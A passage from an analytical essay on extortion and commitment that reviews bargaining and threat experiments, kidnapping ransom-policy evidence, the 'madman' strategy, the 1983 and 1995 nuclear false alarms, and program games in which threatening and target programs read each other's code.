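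Responders refused more often when the alternative was an equal split than when it was 2–8. If they were refusing in order to deter, we might expect the most refusals with the 2–8 alternative, because a known refuser gains most there. The pattern looks more like resentment, since a proposer is easier to blame for passing up an equal split than for not giving away eight points out of ten.

One could still defend the deterrence explanation. A proposer who can't tell which responders will refuse 8–2 does better to offer 5–5 if she expects more than 37.5% of them to refuse. She does better to offer 2–8 only if she expects more than 75% to refuse. The actual refusal rate was high enough to make 5–5 her best offer, but far too low to justify offering 2–8. Responders may have sensed that refusing 8–2 would not get them the larger concession.

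The 18% refusal rate when the proposer had no choice is harder to explain as deterrence. No one outside the experiment learned who had refused, so refusing couldn't build a reputation either.

In *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, Rotemberg explains refusals by supposing that people get angry at anyone who shows less than a minimum level of altruism. This fits Blount's results fairly well, because people can't infer anyone's altruism from an unequal split chosen by a random device.

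But anger may itself be a deterrence policy. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, argue that anger and vengefulness evolved because they commit people to acts that would otherwise be irrational. A responder who refuses a low offer gives up the money offered, but being the sort of person who refuses can get her better offers, provided others can tell that she is committed. On this view, an angry responder needn't be thinking about deterrence.

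If that is right, it would make sense that people get less angry at chance than at a person, and that their anger misfires in an anonymous laboratory. A target's own anger would also not be good evidence that her adversary is responsive. She may be angry because the demand looks deliberate, and a blind committer's demand can look just as deliberate.

### Stubborn robots and their imitators

Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested how people bargain when they don't know whom they are facing. They used Abreu and Gul's model, in which either bargainer may be stubborn, and added computer players with fixed demands as the stubborn types. Both sides first named the share they wanted. If the two claims added up to more than was available, each side repeatedly chose between insisting on its claim and giving in.

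Many participants imitated the computers, as the theory predicts. Others opened with claims low enough to be compatible with the computers' demands, in effect conceding before they found out whether their opponent was stubborn. Participants also made aggressive demands more often and stayed in disputes longer than the theory predicts.

A later experiment lets us estimate how often a stubborn demand comes from a stubborn opponent. For *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022) recruited 392 students, who earned an average of €24 in Oslo and €32 in Copenhagen. The students played up to ten games with changing partners. In each game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrank by 10% after every round without agreement.

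In some sessions, two of every ten players were robots that demanded 70% of the sum and never accepted less. The experimenters announced this, and each participant had a 25% chance of facing a robot in any game. In these sessions, 45% of people opened by demanding exactly 70%, whereas 11% opened by demanding more than two-thirds in sessions without robots.

Suppose 1,000 people in the robot sessions each wait for an opponent's opening demand. About 250 of the opponents are robots, which all demand 70%. About 340 of the 750 human opponents also demand 70%. Seeing this demand therefore raises the chance that the opponent is a robot from 25% to about 43%, but someone who concluded that she was facing a robot would still be wrong more often than right.

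To estimate how many of these humans were imitators, Heggedal and colleagues ran other sessions in which either player could end the game. Each player would then get a third of the original sum, an amount that shrank at the same rate. A responder does better by ending the game than by accepting 30%, so a strategist gains nothing by imitating a robot. The share of people who opened by demanding 70% fell from 45% to 13%. They treat those who still made such demands as truly obstinate, and infer that about a third of all participants had been imitating the robots.

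On these figures, imitators made about 41% of the demands for 70% in the original robot sessions, obstinate people made 17%, and robots made the rest. But the category of obstinate people is unreliable, because in the sessions without robots or a way out, only half of those who opened by demanding more than two-thirds demanded that much again at their next turn. Some of them may have been confused or trying their luck. Even the experimenters, who can see every move, have difficulty telling which people are committed.

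The sessions with a way out also suggest that a target can discourage imitators without getting better at recognising them, provided she has an alternative that is better than giving in. For example, someone with good backups can refuse a ransomware attacker whether or not he is bluffing, so attackers who know about the backups gain nothing by seeming stubborn.

In the experiment, though, the way out saved no money overall. It reduced the average delay from 1.6 rounds to 0.3, but many people also took it when they had been offered more than a third. They apparently preferred equal shares of a smaller sum to an unequal split that would have paid them more, and this wasted about as much of the sum as delay had before.

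In one variation, Heggedal and colleagues exposed imitators by telling each player after the game whether the opponent had been a robot or a human. The share of people demanding 70% changed by less than one percentage point. The imitators remained anonymous and moved on to another partner, so exposure had little consequence for them beyond possible embarrassment. It would probably have more effect on an extortionist whose next target can find out what he did to the last one.

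In the sessions without robots, there was no measurable imitation, even though about one person in ten seemed obstinate. Heggedal and colleagues suspect that imitation needs a shared idea of what a stubborn opponent would demand, which the announcement about robots had provided. They didn't measure beliefs directly, so this is a conjecture. If it is true, imitators may be less common outside the laboratory, except where a notorious gang or government has already shown people how a stubborn adversary behaves.

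### Beliefs that people bring with them

Telling participants how common a type of player is doesn't guarantee that they will believe it. Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, found signs of such disbelief in a lending game. In each of eight rounds, a lender decides whether to lend, and the borrower then decides whether to repay. Most borrowers earn more by keeping the money, but the experimenters gave a few of them payoffs that favored repaying.

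This is the chain-store game with a reputation for honesty instead of fighting. So in theory, ordinary borrowers should repay at first and default more and more often towards the end. Participants behaved roughly as the theory predicts, but only if we assume they began with a "homemade prior", a belief that about 17% of players would cooperate even against their own interests.

Suppose an experimenter announces that 10% of borrowers prefer to repay. A lender who believes this but also expects 17% of the other borrowers to repay anyway will act as if the figure were about 25%. A target outside the laboratory has no announced figure to start from, so her prior is entirely homemade.

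The theory did less well in a later test. Other experimenters repeated the game with the same payoffs and got similar results, but when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour didn't shift in the direction the theory predicted. Homemade priors of this kind couldn't explain the discrepancy. People may build reputations without calculating their value the way Kreps and Wilson's chain owner does.

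Another experiment tested Bagwell's argument that a commitment loses its value if others might misperceive it even slightly. In *Perfect versus Imperfect Observability*, Huck and Müller (2000) had one player move first and gave the other an unreliable signal of that move, varying the signal's reliability across three versions of the game. Once players had some experience, their behaviour didn't support Bagwell's prediction. This suggests that an extortionist's visible commitment device may keep its value even if the target could misread it.

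### Whether people carry out their threats

Unlike the robots, most people who make threats can choose whether to carry them out, and in the laboratory they often back down. In *Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2019) review an experiment by Ellingsen and Johannesson in which participants made nine threats. In five cases the threatener had to decide whether to follow through, and only one did, but five cases are far too few to establish a rate.

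Dufwenberg and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, and *Credible Threats* is a later draft of the same study. They recruited 294 people, who earned about $24 each. One player, the target, could share $20 on terms that favoured the other player or grab an extra $10. In one version, sharing gave her $7 and him $13, while grabbing gave her $17 and him $3. If she grabbed, he could accept this or punish her by cutting both payoffs to zero. In half the sessions, he could send her a message first, and just over half of the messages contained a threat to punish.

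The threats worked fairly well. Targets shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% of the time after any other message. In a longer version of the game, the sender could write only after the target had grabbed once. Targets then backed down 55% of the time after a threat and 34% otherwise.

When targets grabbed despite a threat, the other player punished them 43% of the time, compared with 18% after other messages. A threat was therefore evidence that punishment was more likely, although players did not carry out most of the threats that targets defied. This may be partly because more punitive people send more threats. In a survey afterwards, players who had sent more threats said they were more willing to punish unfair treatment.

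Targets took the threats too seriously on average. Before choosing, they estimated the chance that the other player would punish a grab, while he reported how likely he was to do so. Here are the averages for the shorter game:

| | Target's estimate of punishment | Other player's plan to punish |
|---|---|---|
| No messages allowed | 41% | 38% |
| Messages allowed | 60% | 45% |

Being able to send messages made the other player somewhat more inclined to punish, but it raised the target's fear of punishment much more. These are averages over all messages, so the gap for threats alone may differ.

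### Anger at an unexpected refusal

Punishing a target who has already grabbed the money is costly and achieves nothing in a single encounter. Dufwenberg and colleagues explain why people do it with a model of anger. A player's frustration *F* is the gap between what he expected to earn and the most he can still earn. He then acts as if he were maximising

his own payoff − *θF* × the target's payoff,

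where *θ* measures how prone he is to anger.

Suppose he expected the target to share and give him $13. She grabs instead, so the most he can now get is $3, and *F* is 10. Accepting is worth 3 − *θ* × 10 × 17 to him and punishing is worth 0, so he punishes if *θ* is above about 0.018, which is only a slight tendency to anger. If he had expected her to grab all along, *F* would be 0 and he would take the $3, however prone to anger he was.

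This gives a target another reason to be known for refusing, since anyone who threatens her anyway will be less frustrated when she refuses. According to this model, a target who has always paid and then refuses without warning is in the worst position. A threat also makes things worse for her if it raises the threatener's hopes.

The evidence for the model is suggestive. Players who were more confident that the target would share were more likely to punish her if she grabbed. In the sessions with messages, *Credible Threats* estimates that the odds of punishment were about 3.7 times as high for players who were certain the target would share as for players who were certain she wouldn't, after allowing for whether the player had sent a threat. But the experimenters didn't assign these expectations at random. A player who firmly intended to punish might expect his target to sense this and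 share, in which case his intention would explain his expectation.

Other tests of the model have had mixed results. According to Dufwenberg and colleagues, Persson (2018) found that unexpected losses affected people's emotions but not their behaviour. Aina and colleagues (2018) found that people with high expectations punished more if they decided on the spot, but not if they had to say in advance what they would do.

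That last result also bears on the ultimatum experiments. Both Blount's study and that of Falk and colleagues asked for decisions in advance, so they may have measured something closer to a policy than to how people react in the moment. A target who calmly resolves to refuse all extortion may act quite differently when a threat arrives, and the extortionist may also act differently than planned when the target refuses.

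None of these experiments tests whether a threat depended on a prediction about the particular person who received it. In Dufwenberg and colleagues' study, players met a new stranger each round, so they could only guess how targets in general would respond. They sent more threats as the first half of the session went on, perhaps because they noticed that threats worked. An experimenter could test for dependence on the particular target directly by letting players see her past refusals before they decide whether to threaten her.

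The small stakes are also a problem, because the cost of punishing made a large difference even within this experiment. In the shorter game without messages, players punished 65% of grabs when punishing cost them $1, but only 8% when it cost $5. Allowing messages narrowed the gap to 50% and 20%. We can't safely extrapolate from these amounts to a kidnapper who risks prison or a government that risks a war.

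## Kidnappings, nuclear crises and false alarms

Outside the laboratory, someone who receives a ransom note has to infer from the kidnapper's behaviour whether he is responsive. Five kinds of behaviour might help:

| Behaviour | Who would show it | How easily an adversary can fake or hide it |
|---|---|---|
| He picks victims who are likely to pay and leaves refusers alone | Responsive threateners | To look blind, he has to threaten people he expects to refuse, which is expensive |
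| He fits the demand to what the victim can pay | Anyone who wants the money, including a blind committer | Very easily, by naming a different sum |
| He investigates the victim beforehand | Responsive threateners, and anyone who has to plan a capture | He can usually hide it |
| He softens or gives up after an early refusal | Anyone without a binding commitment | He can hide it by harming one victim, which costs him little if he holds several |
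| He spends heavily on making the threat known | Threateners who need the target to hear it, and people who want an audience | He can't easily fake the spending, but others can misread its purpose |

A malfunctioning system would usually show none of these, though a faulty billing computer can still tailor a demand to a customer's account. An irrational agent might show any of them.

### How kidnappers have behaved

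The best historical example of the first signal comes from Argentina. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) draws on four decades of studying hostage-taking and advising negotiators. He reports that in the early 1970s, the Argentine government refused to bargain with urban guerrillas, but companies paid for their executives. The guerrillas switched from kidnapping officials to kidnapping executives. We would expect responsive threateners to do this, although the government's refusal seems to have moved the kidnappings to other victims instead of preventing them.

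A kidnapper may also choose a victim because the victim resists. Felix Batista, an American who had helped negotiate many ransoms in Mexico, disappeared there after giving businessmen a seminar on avoiding abduction. Some people took his disappearance as a warning from the gangs not to resist. If they were right, the gang was like the extortionist who occasionally nukes a rock, and anyone judging it by this one victim would have wrongly concluded that it didn't care whether its targets would refuse.

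Ransom demands in Argentina rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions as companies kept paying. In Brazil, the government released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss ambassador the following year. The kidnappers were evidently learning what they could get. But a kidnapper's prediction of the response can affect how much he demands without affecting his decision to kidnap. A guerrilla who would seize an ambassador for the publicity alone may still demand as many prisoners as he thinks the government will release.

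A demand that nobody could meet is more informative. In 1973 the Palestinian group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Sirhan Sirhan, Senator Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon publicly refused, and within hours the group killed both diplomats and a Belgian official. Jenkins notes that terrorists sometimes make demands they know will fail so that they can blame a government for the deaths. But the group may have demanded more than it expected to get because it planned to bargain, and it made other demands that governments could have met.

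A target learns little from a kidnapper's preparation without knowing what he was preparing for. A kidnapper who has learned his victim's route to work has shown only that he wants to catch him. If he has also found out whether the victim's employer carries ransom insurance, he was probably predicting the employer's response. Antonio Savasta led the Venice branch of the Red Brigades, an Italian terrorist group. Jenkins thought that Savasta was competent at abducting people but not at bargaining over them, and that he killed his hostages by default. In 1981 his group kidnapped an executive, made no demands, and killed him after 47 days.

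A captor's reaction to an early refusal is hard to interpret because the captor may have other ways to get paid. In 1970 and 1971, Uruguay's government refused to exchange prisoners for four foreigners held by the Tupamaros, a guerrilla group. The Tupamaros killed an American police adviser after ten days. They released an American agricultural adviser after about seven months, when he had a heart attack. They released a Brazilian consul after six months, reportedly because his family paid, and the British ambassador after eight. People counted the ambassador's release as a victory for refusing to negotiate until a newspaper reported in 2002 that someone had secretly paid £42,000.

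Even without secret payments, a kidnapper who gave up after a refusal would show mainly that his threat wasn't credible. He may have seized the victim without making any prediction and then lost his nerve. A kidnapper who kills the victim may also have predicted payment and been wrong.

Spending on publicity is ambiguous for a different reason. Cragin, writing about kidnappings by the Islamic State (ISIS), says the group's online videos of killings showed viewers its ruthlessness and determination. Jenkins suggests that such killings can attract recruits and also put pressure on governments whose citizens the group still holds. The same video could therefore come from a captor who wants an audience or from one who hopes to be paid for the next hostage. A captor who wanted only a ransom from one family would not need to publish it.

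### Whether kidnappers avoid citizens of states that refuse

If kidnappers are responsive and know which governments pay, they should take citizens of those countries more often. David Cohen, a US Treasury official, said in 2012 that recent trends appeared to show this. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested the idea on kidnappings of citizens from three groups of countries. Jenkins reports how often the kidnappers won concessions:

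| Nationality of hostages | Cases with concessions, 1978–2000 | Cases with concessions, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries reported to pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

One group was the United States and the United Kingdom, which both say they never pay. The third group overlaps with the second because most of the ten countries are in the European Union.

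Brandt and his co-authors used a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model, which treats the number of kidnappings in each period as varying randomly around an average rate and estimates when that rate changed. They then asked whether kidnappers' earlier successes in negotiation preceded more kidnappings of people from the same group of countries. They estimate that these successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period from 1978.

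*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by Mellon, Bergen and Sterman of the Washington think tank New America, reaches a nearly opposite conclusion, finding no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken hostage. They compiled a database of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. The most common nationalities were American (225), Italian (148), French (143) and British (137).

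Jenkins finds the same in a database that goes back to 1970. It lists 356 Americans, 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans, so the two countries that most firmly refuse to pay ransoms have the most citizens in it. He also cites a study by Loertscher and Milton (2015), who found no discernible rise in kidnappings of French citizens, although the press often accuses France of paying.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Brandt and colleagues estimate how many more Americans kidnappers would have taken if the United States had paid more often. That number could be large even if Americans were already the most frequent victims. Jenkins writes that the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping seems stronger than the evidence that refusal deters it. Taken literally, both claims compare a state that pays with one that refuses, so it is odd that the evidence for one would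 be stronger. The difference makes sense if paying raises kidnappings above their old level while refusing leaves them there, because a government that refuses would then not see the decline it hoped for.

The raw counts also leave out exposure, the number of people of each nationality within reach of kidnappers. Suppose 10,000 Americans and 5,000 French people work in a region, and kidnappers take 30 of each. The totals are equal, but a French worker is twice as likely to be taken. Ignoring exposure can also suggest a causal link that doesn't exist. Jenkins notes that al-Qaeda's kidnappers after 2001 often operated in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find. If fighting there gave kidnappers more Europeans to seize and more chances to win concessions, kidnappings and concessions would have risen together even if neither caused the other.

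Many kidnappers don't choose victims by nationality. Loertscher and Milton concluded that kidnappers often seize whoever is within reach, and in some countries criminal gangs take anyone they can and sell the hostages to terrorists. This makes any deterrent effect hard to detect. Kidnappers took about eight Americans a year on average. If a belief that the United States would refuse had stopped a fifth of these kidnappings, the average would have fallen to 6.4. Even if nothing else changed, distinguishing that drop from chance would take more than twenty years of records before the change and another twenty after it. In reality, much else changed: the database records 118 American victims in the 1990s and 48 in the following decade.

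Secret and private payments further complicate the comparison. In the 1980s the Reagan administration publicly refused to make concessions while secretly selling arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon. As some hostages came home, the captors kidnapped others. The United States has also generally let families and employers pay, so a kidnapper who wants money may correctly expect to profit from taking an American even if he believes the government won't pay.

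Finally, the records leave out kidnappings that were deterred by a refusal to pay, which are the cases we most need to know about. They also miss some kidnappings that did happen, because New America's figures cover cases that became public, as PBS reported. Families who pay quietly have little reason to publicise the kidnapping, so counts for countries that pay may be too low.

Captors do seem to respond to nationality after the capture. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union outside Britain, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. ISIS murdered three of the four Americans it held in Syria, and the fourth died in captivity, but it released 14 of its 16 hostages from continental Europe. Hostility to the United States may explain part of this difference. France is a partial check, because it tried to become stricter about paying ransoms in 2010. Of the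 16 French deaths in the database, 12 came after that. But France also attempted more rescues, which killed some hostages, and it didn't stop paying altogether.

So a traveller may be in much the same position as the subject of the embarrassing photograph, for whom a reputation for refusing would prevent the letter but not the publication. Her government's policy may affect whether anyone asks for a ransom and whether she survives, but do little to prevent her capture. There is still fairly good evidence that concessions encourage further kidnapping, especially where the same group can collect repeatedly, as in Argentina, but it doesn't show that an individual kidnapper would have left her alone if he had known she was American.

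### Captors who gain even from refusal

Lapan and Sandler offer an explanation of why some kidnappers ignore refusal. In their model, the government first decides how much to spend on security, which determines how likely a hostage mission is to fail. The terrorists then decide whether to attack. If they do, the mission may fail, succeed and win a concession, or succeed and meet a refusal.

Let θ be the chance that the mission fails and *p* the chance that a successful one wins a concession. Suppose the terrorists gain *m* from a concession, gain *n* from holding hostages without one, and lose *c* if the mission fails. They attack if

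(1 − θ)[*pm* + (1 − *p*)*n*] − θ*c* > 0.

A policy of never conceding makes *p* zero if the terrorists believe it. But they still get *n*, which can include more than publicity. Jenkins writes that the captors in Lebanon gained political importance and protection from American retaliation just by holding hostages.

Here is what the terrorists expect to gain if a concession is worth 10 to them, holding hostages without one is worth 2, and failure costs 5:

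| Chance that the mission fails | They expect a concession half the time | They expect certain refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 2.7 | −0.1 |

When missions fail 20% of the time, these terrorists attack regardless of how they expect the government to respond. When missions fail 30% of the time, they attack only if they think the government might concede. Better security can therefore make a group responsive without changing its aims, so that refusing to concede deters attacks it couldn't deter before.

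This fits Jenkins's finding that catching kidnappers and destroying their groups reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions. In the United States, the authorities let families pay ransoms and used the negotiations to trace the kidnappers. Once they were catching nearly all kidnappers, the crime became rare, although families still paid. Sandler and Arce report that terrorists also responded to obstacles, switching from hijacking planes to kidnapping as soon as airports installed metal detectors in 1973. This shows that they cared about failing, but they may still have been indifferent to whether anyone paid.

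The fanatical groups mentioned earlier gain even from a failed mission, so *c* is negative and no amount of security deters them. Other captors want the victim dead. *Four Myths About Ransoms* describes Hervé Gourdel, a French hiker whom ISIS kidnapped and beheaded in Algeria. His captors could probably have got a large ransom, since the French government is widely rumoured to pay, but they apparently preferred to use his death in a propaganda video.

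### Leaders who try to seem mad

Governments have sometimes tried to look as though no predicted response would deter them. In the "madman" strategy, a leader tries to make an implausible threat credible by seeming not to care how much carrying it out would harm him. Talmadge and Seitz (2025), in *Why Trump's madman act doesn't work*, distinguish between a leader whose extreme views lead him to weigh that harm differently from most people and one who is unable to weigh it at all. The commitment of a leader with extreme views can still depend on the target's predicted response, because he may have chosen a target he expects to yield.

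Nixon tried the strategy in October 1969. He secretly raised the alert level of American nuclear forces, hoping that Soviet leaders would fear what he might do over Vietnam and press North Vietnam to compromise. Late that month, bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols over the Arctic. The alert was visible enough for Soviet intelligence to notice, but Nixon attached no explicit demand to it. Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri argue that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev didn't understand what Nixon meant. The patrols could easily have looked like an exercise or a defensive precaution.

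According to an article republished by Tufts University, participants and scholars agree that Nixon's attempts to seem mad won him no concessions. The 1969 alert was expensive and dangerous, but a target who doesn't know what the other side wants can't infer much about a threat from that. If Brezhnev never recognised the alert as a threat, its failure is also weak evidence of how he would have responded had he believed Nixon was mad.

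McManus (2020), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, studied many leaders statistically, measuring their reputations for madness by how often news reports used words for madness to describe them. Her corrected results cover 62,384 observations and 759 militarised disputes. Each observation represents one country's opportunity to start a dispute with another in a given year.

A strong reputation for madness made a leader more likely to become a target. By our calculation from her estimates, if the target leader had such a reputation, the chance of a dispute would rise from an average of 0.7% to about 6%. When leaders with this reputation started disputes themselves, their opponents were also more likely to respond with military threats or force, a chance that would rise from an average of 42% to about 59%.

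The main exception is that opponents were less likely to respond militarily to a leader whom people considered only slightly mad and whose country held less than about 40% of the two countries' combined military power. McManus suggests that strong reputations for madness backfire because opponents don't trust a madman to keep the peace after he gets what he wants.

Madness can make a leader more likely to attack after a concession as well as after a refusal. Suppose the target loses 20 by meeting a demand and 100 if attacked. If a sane leader would attack 30% of the time after a refusal and never after a concession, the target loses 30 on average by refusing and 20 by conceding. If a mad leader would attack 60% of the time after a refusal and 45% after a concession, the target loses 60 on average by refusing and 65 by conceding. The target therefore does better to refuse the mad leader, even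 though he is more frightening.

Another of her estimates suggests that a reputation for madness is a poor guide to how committed someone is. Leaders with strong reputations for madness responded militarily about half as often as the average leader when other states started disputes with them. Leaders who truly didn't care about costs would presumably have fought back more. But the estimate shrinks and loses statistical significance in some versions of the analysis, including one that counts each dispute's target only once.

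The results also depend heavily on a few leaders. Only about 0.5% of the leaders in the larger dataset had strong reputations for madness, and 12 of the 20 observations that most influence the deterrence results involve Saddam Hussein. The deterrence results hold when McManus averages reputations over five or ten years, but the finding that opponents fight back against mad leaders does not.

*Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz 2023) is more favourable to the strategy. In five survey experiments, perceived madness gave leaders a limited advantage in bargaining with foreign adversaries but significantly reduced their support at home. Experiments avoid one problem with the historical data, which is that leaders with a reputation for madness differ from others in many other ways. But answering a survey is very different from deciding whether to risk a war.

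According to the Tufts article, McManus's initial research suggested that seeming mad helps leaders more if their goals seem mad than if their methods do. It also helps more if the madness seems limited to one issue. A leader who is fanatical about a single island might be satisfied if he got it, so his opponents have more reason to concede.

Sane leaders may feign madness even if it seldom works, because they may overestimate its effect. Targets therefore can't safely take apparent madness at face value. Latham (2026) describes erratic threats and sudden reversals as newly popular in foreign policy, and says the White House apparently treats unpredictability as an asset. Talmadge and Seitz quote Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who explained the administration's changing tariffs in 2025 as "strategic uncertainty". His statement is better evidence that the unpredictability is deliberate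 than foreign governments could get by watching the tariffs change, but they still don't know which threats Washington would have made if it had predicted that they would refuse.

In models of feigned madness, a sane leader may copy a mad one's actions exactly, so that a target learns nothing from them. Historical cases pose a more ordinary problem because we often don't know why even a famous crisis ended. In 1985 kidnappers in Beirut seized four Soviet diplomats and killed one. In the popular version, Soviet agents cut off a body part from a relative of the group's leader, and the kidnappers released the other three. But Soviet officials told Jenkins that they had got the diplomats back by persuading Syria to stop fighting the group on whose behalf the kidnappers had acted. The kidnappers may therefore have released the diplomats because brutality frightened them, or because they got at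 least part of what they wanted.

### Two false alarms

Sometimes there is no adversary. In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker outside Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then reported four more. Tensions were already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

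A missile from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive. Petrov had only a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, so that they would have time to decide what to do. Ground radar couldn't help him yet, because missiles would appear over the horizon only much later in their flight. He reported a false alarm, and the radars later detected nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile exhaust.

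Petrov had two main reasons for his judgement, though he later said he had never been certain. The satellite system was new and he didn't fully trust it. He also expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, since five missiles would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate with nearly everything it had. This second reason gives a useful general test for malfunctions, which is to ask whether anyone who had decided to do such a thing would have done it this way.

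Suppose, for example, that on a given night a false alarm is 100 times as likely as an attack. An alarm then means there is about a 1% chance of an attack. If a fault is also ten times as likely as an attacker to produce a report of only five missiles, such a report lowers the chance to about 0.1%. These numbers are invented, and the 1% would be higher in a tense month, but a report of only five missiles would lower the chance of an attack from any starting point.

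On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. To Russian radar operators, the fast, multi-stage rocket resembled a missile from an American submarine. The scientists had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message hadn't reached the radar crew. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

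This time the sensors worked and the rocket was real, but the organisation that should have passed on the message failed to do so. Petrov's main argument was also less reassuring, because a single missile exploding high above Russia might have blinded the radars just before a larger attack. A missile from a submarine could reach Moscow in roughly ten to fifteen minutes, and the radar crew had already used some of that time. After several minutes of tracking, the Russians could see that the rocket was heading away from their territory. It came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Some specialists on Russia's nuclear forces doubt that the country was ever close to launching, but even in the most alarming accounts, the rocket's path showed that it was not an attack.

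The possible mistakes were very unequal:

| | Striking back at a false alarm | Dismissing a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | The Soviet Union starts a nuclear war and the United States retaliates. | Five missiles hit, perhaps followed by more. Many Soviet missiles are lost in their silos, but submarines survive. |
| 1995 | Russia starts a nuclear war over a scientific rocket. | Russia may lose its radars, and perhaps its leaders, before it can order a response. |

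Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real, *W* the extra harm from waiting if it is, and *L* the harm from striking back if it isn't. Striking back immediately is better only if *pW* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. If *L* is 100 times *W*, the leaders have to be more than 99% sure that the attack is real.

Waiting needn't weaken deterrence much either. An attacker who expects retaliation has good reason to hold back, whether it would come in ten minutes or two hours, provided he can't prevent it in the meantime. A state with submarines that can survive a first strike can therefore keep a firm policy of retaliating and still wait to find out whether it was attacked. If its forces or leaders are vulnerable, waiting is much riskier. An adversary who knew that the other side dismissed small launches as false alarms might start with a small one, so the test that helped Petrov would be less safe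 as a published rule.

We know about both incidents because nobody launched, so they can't show how often people in the same position would make the wrong decision. Petrov said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he thought that if someone else had been on duty that night, they would have reported an attack.

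## What reading an adversary's source code can settle

Petrov had to guess what a real attacker would do. If the adversary is a program, its target may be able to read its source code, the text that specifies what it does with any input. The target in Mechanical Blackmail learned little from the countdown's code, because that code was the same whichever woman had started the countdown. Here we suppose she can read the code that decided whether to threaten her.

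### Program games

In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before acting. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, trace the idea to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. The standard example is a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates only with its exact copy:

```
def clique(other):
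    if other == clique:      # compares the two texts
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

If both players submit this program, both cooperate. Neither gains by switching, because the other's program would then defect. Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium in 2004. He proved that program equilibria can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what she could secure if the others tried to minimize her payoff.

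That condition allows extortion. If an adversary can do 100 units of harm, he can submit a program that spares a target only if her code is an exact copy of a particular program that pays him 99. The target then does best to submit that program, since she loses 100 with any other. But there is also an equilibrium in which she refuses everyone and he leaves her alone, so the ability to read code doesn't determine whether she pays.

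Using programs like these doesn't require logical decision theory either. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that followers of CDT can use them too, because a program has an ordinary causal effect on another program that reads it.

### Two threateners and a test

The two adversaries below both do harm if the target refuses. The target's program takes an adversary's program as input and returns the answer she would give to its threat.

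```
def forecaster(target):
    if target(forecaster) == "pay":
        return "threaten"
    return "leave alone"

def blind(target):
    return "threaten"
```

Someone who pays gets the same threat from both. But a reader can see that `forecaster` runs the target's program first and that `blind` never looks at it. She can also test them on a target that always refuses:

```
def refuser(adversary):
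    return "refuse"
```

`forecaster` leaves `refuser` alone, and `blind` threatens it. This is the test of responsiveness from the beginning, whether the adversary would still have threatened had it predicted refusal, and here the target can actually run it. She can even build it into her own program:

```
def sorter(adversary):
    if adversary(refuser) == "threaten":
        return "pay"
    return "refuse"
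```

When `forecaster` considers threatening `sorter`, it runs `sorter`, which runs `forecaster` on `refuser`. That inner run returns "leave alone", so `sorter` refuses and `forecaster` leaves it alone. `sorter` pays `blind`. With equal numbers of each kind of adversary, a demand of 10 and a harm of 100, a target using `sorter` loses 5 on average, compared with 10 if she always paid and 50 if she always refused.

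This works only if adversaries don't prepare for the test. Consider a third program:

```
def impostor(target):
    if target == refuser or target(impostor) == "pay":
        return "threaten"
    return "leave alone"
```

| Program | Does it threaten `refuser`? | Does it threaten other refusers? | What `sorter` does |
|---|---|---|---|
| `forecaster` | No | No | Refuses |
| `blind` | Yes | Yes | Pays |
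| `impostor` | Yes | No | Pays, by mistake |

`impostor` threatens the one refuser that the target uses for testing and otherwise behaves like `forecaster`. Its author loses almost nothing by making this threat if nobody actually submits `refuser`. The target could reword her test program, but `impostor`'s author can read her code and find the new version there.

### Comparing text and running programs

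Comparing text, as `clique` does, is the simplest way to read code. Neither program has to run the other, so they can't get stuck endlessly predicting each other. But the method is fragile. Cooper and colleagues note that if someone from another community writes a slightly different `clique`, the two versions defect against each other. A target could use text comparison to recognise an exact copy of a threatener that somebody has already analysed, but an adversary can defeat this by adding a blank line to the code.

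A program that runs, or simulates, the other program responds in the same way to programs that behave alike. But two programs may each wait for the result of simulating the other. `sorter` avoids this because it tests the adversary on `refuser`, which doesn't simulate any program. Suppose instead that a target's program simulates how the adversary treats the target herself, and pays if the result is a threat. `forecaster` runs her program, which runs `forecaster`, which runs her program again, and neither ever finishes.

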